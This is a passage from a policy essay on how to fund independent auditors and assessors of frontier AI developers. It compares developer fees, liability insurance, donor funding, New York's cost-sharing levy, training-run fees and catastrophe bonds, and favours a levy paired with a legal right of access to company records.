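Fees create the most direct conflict of interest. Illinois tries to limit it. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and a harsh auditor may lose the next contract. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who contributed to the insurance report, would rather require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer's own money depended on the assessment. This would help with harms that a court can put a dollar value on, but not with disasters too large for any insurer to cover. A draft federal bill would have the government license auditors but let developers hire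 them, which would improve auditors' skill more than their independence.

Donors can act fastest, and they can pay for work that no company or government wants. But their budgets depend partly on the value of AI companies. Public budgets don't, though a new government can cut them. Insurance premiums would be a steady source of funding in a mature market, but most insurers do not yet charge separately for AI.

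New York has already enacted a levy. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires large developers to share the full cost of running the state's office from January 2027. They can't choose the staff or withhold payment after an unwelcome finding. Each developer's share could be small. If six developers split a budget of $15 million equally, each would pay $2.5 million a year, or 0.5 percent of revenue for a company just large enough for the law to cover it.

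Trout (2024) proposed a mandatory fee for each large training run, with a government agency estimating the harm from possible disasters. If the agency kept the money, a higher estimate would increase its income. Trout also recommended basing the fee on the computing power used in training, so a model that hardly anyone used could cost its developer as much as one with a billion users. Investors could bear some of the risk instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes bonds that would help to pay for an AI catastrophe. Developers would pay higher interest if they scored badly on an independent safety index, which someone would still have to produce and pay for.

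A levy seems the best long-term choice if the agency that collects it does not also produce the estimates. Aviation is a partial model, since the regulator pays for the reporting system and NASA runs it. Donors could fund the first few years while legislators work out the details of the levy. Donors can't give an assessor a legal right to see company records, though, so any law that creates a levy should also create that right.
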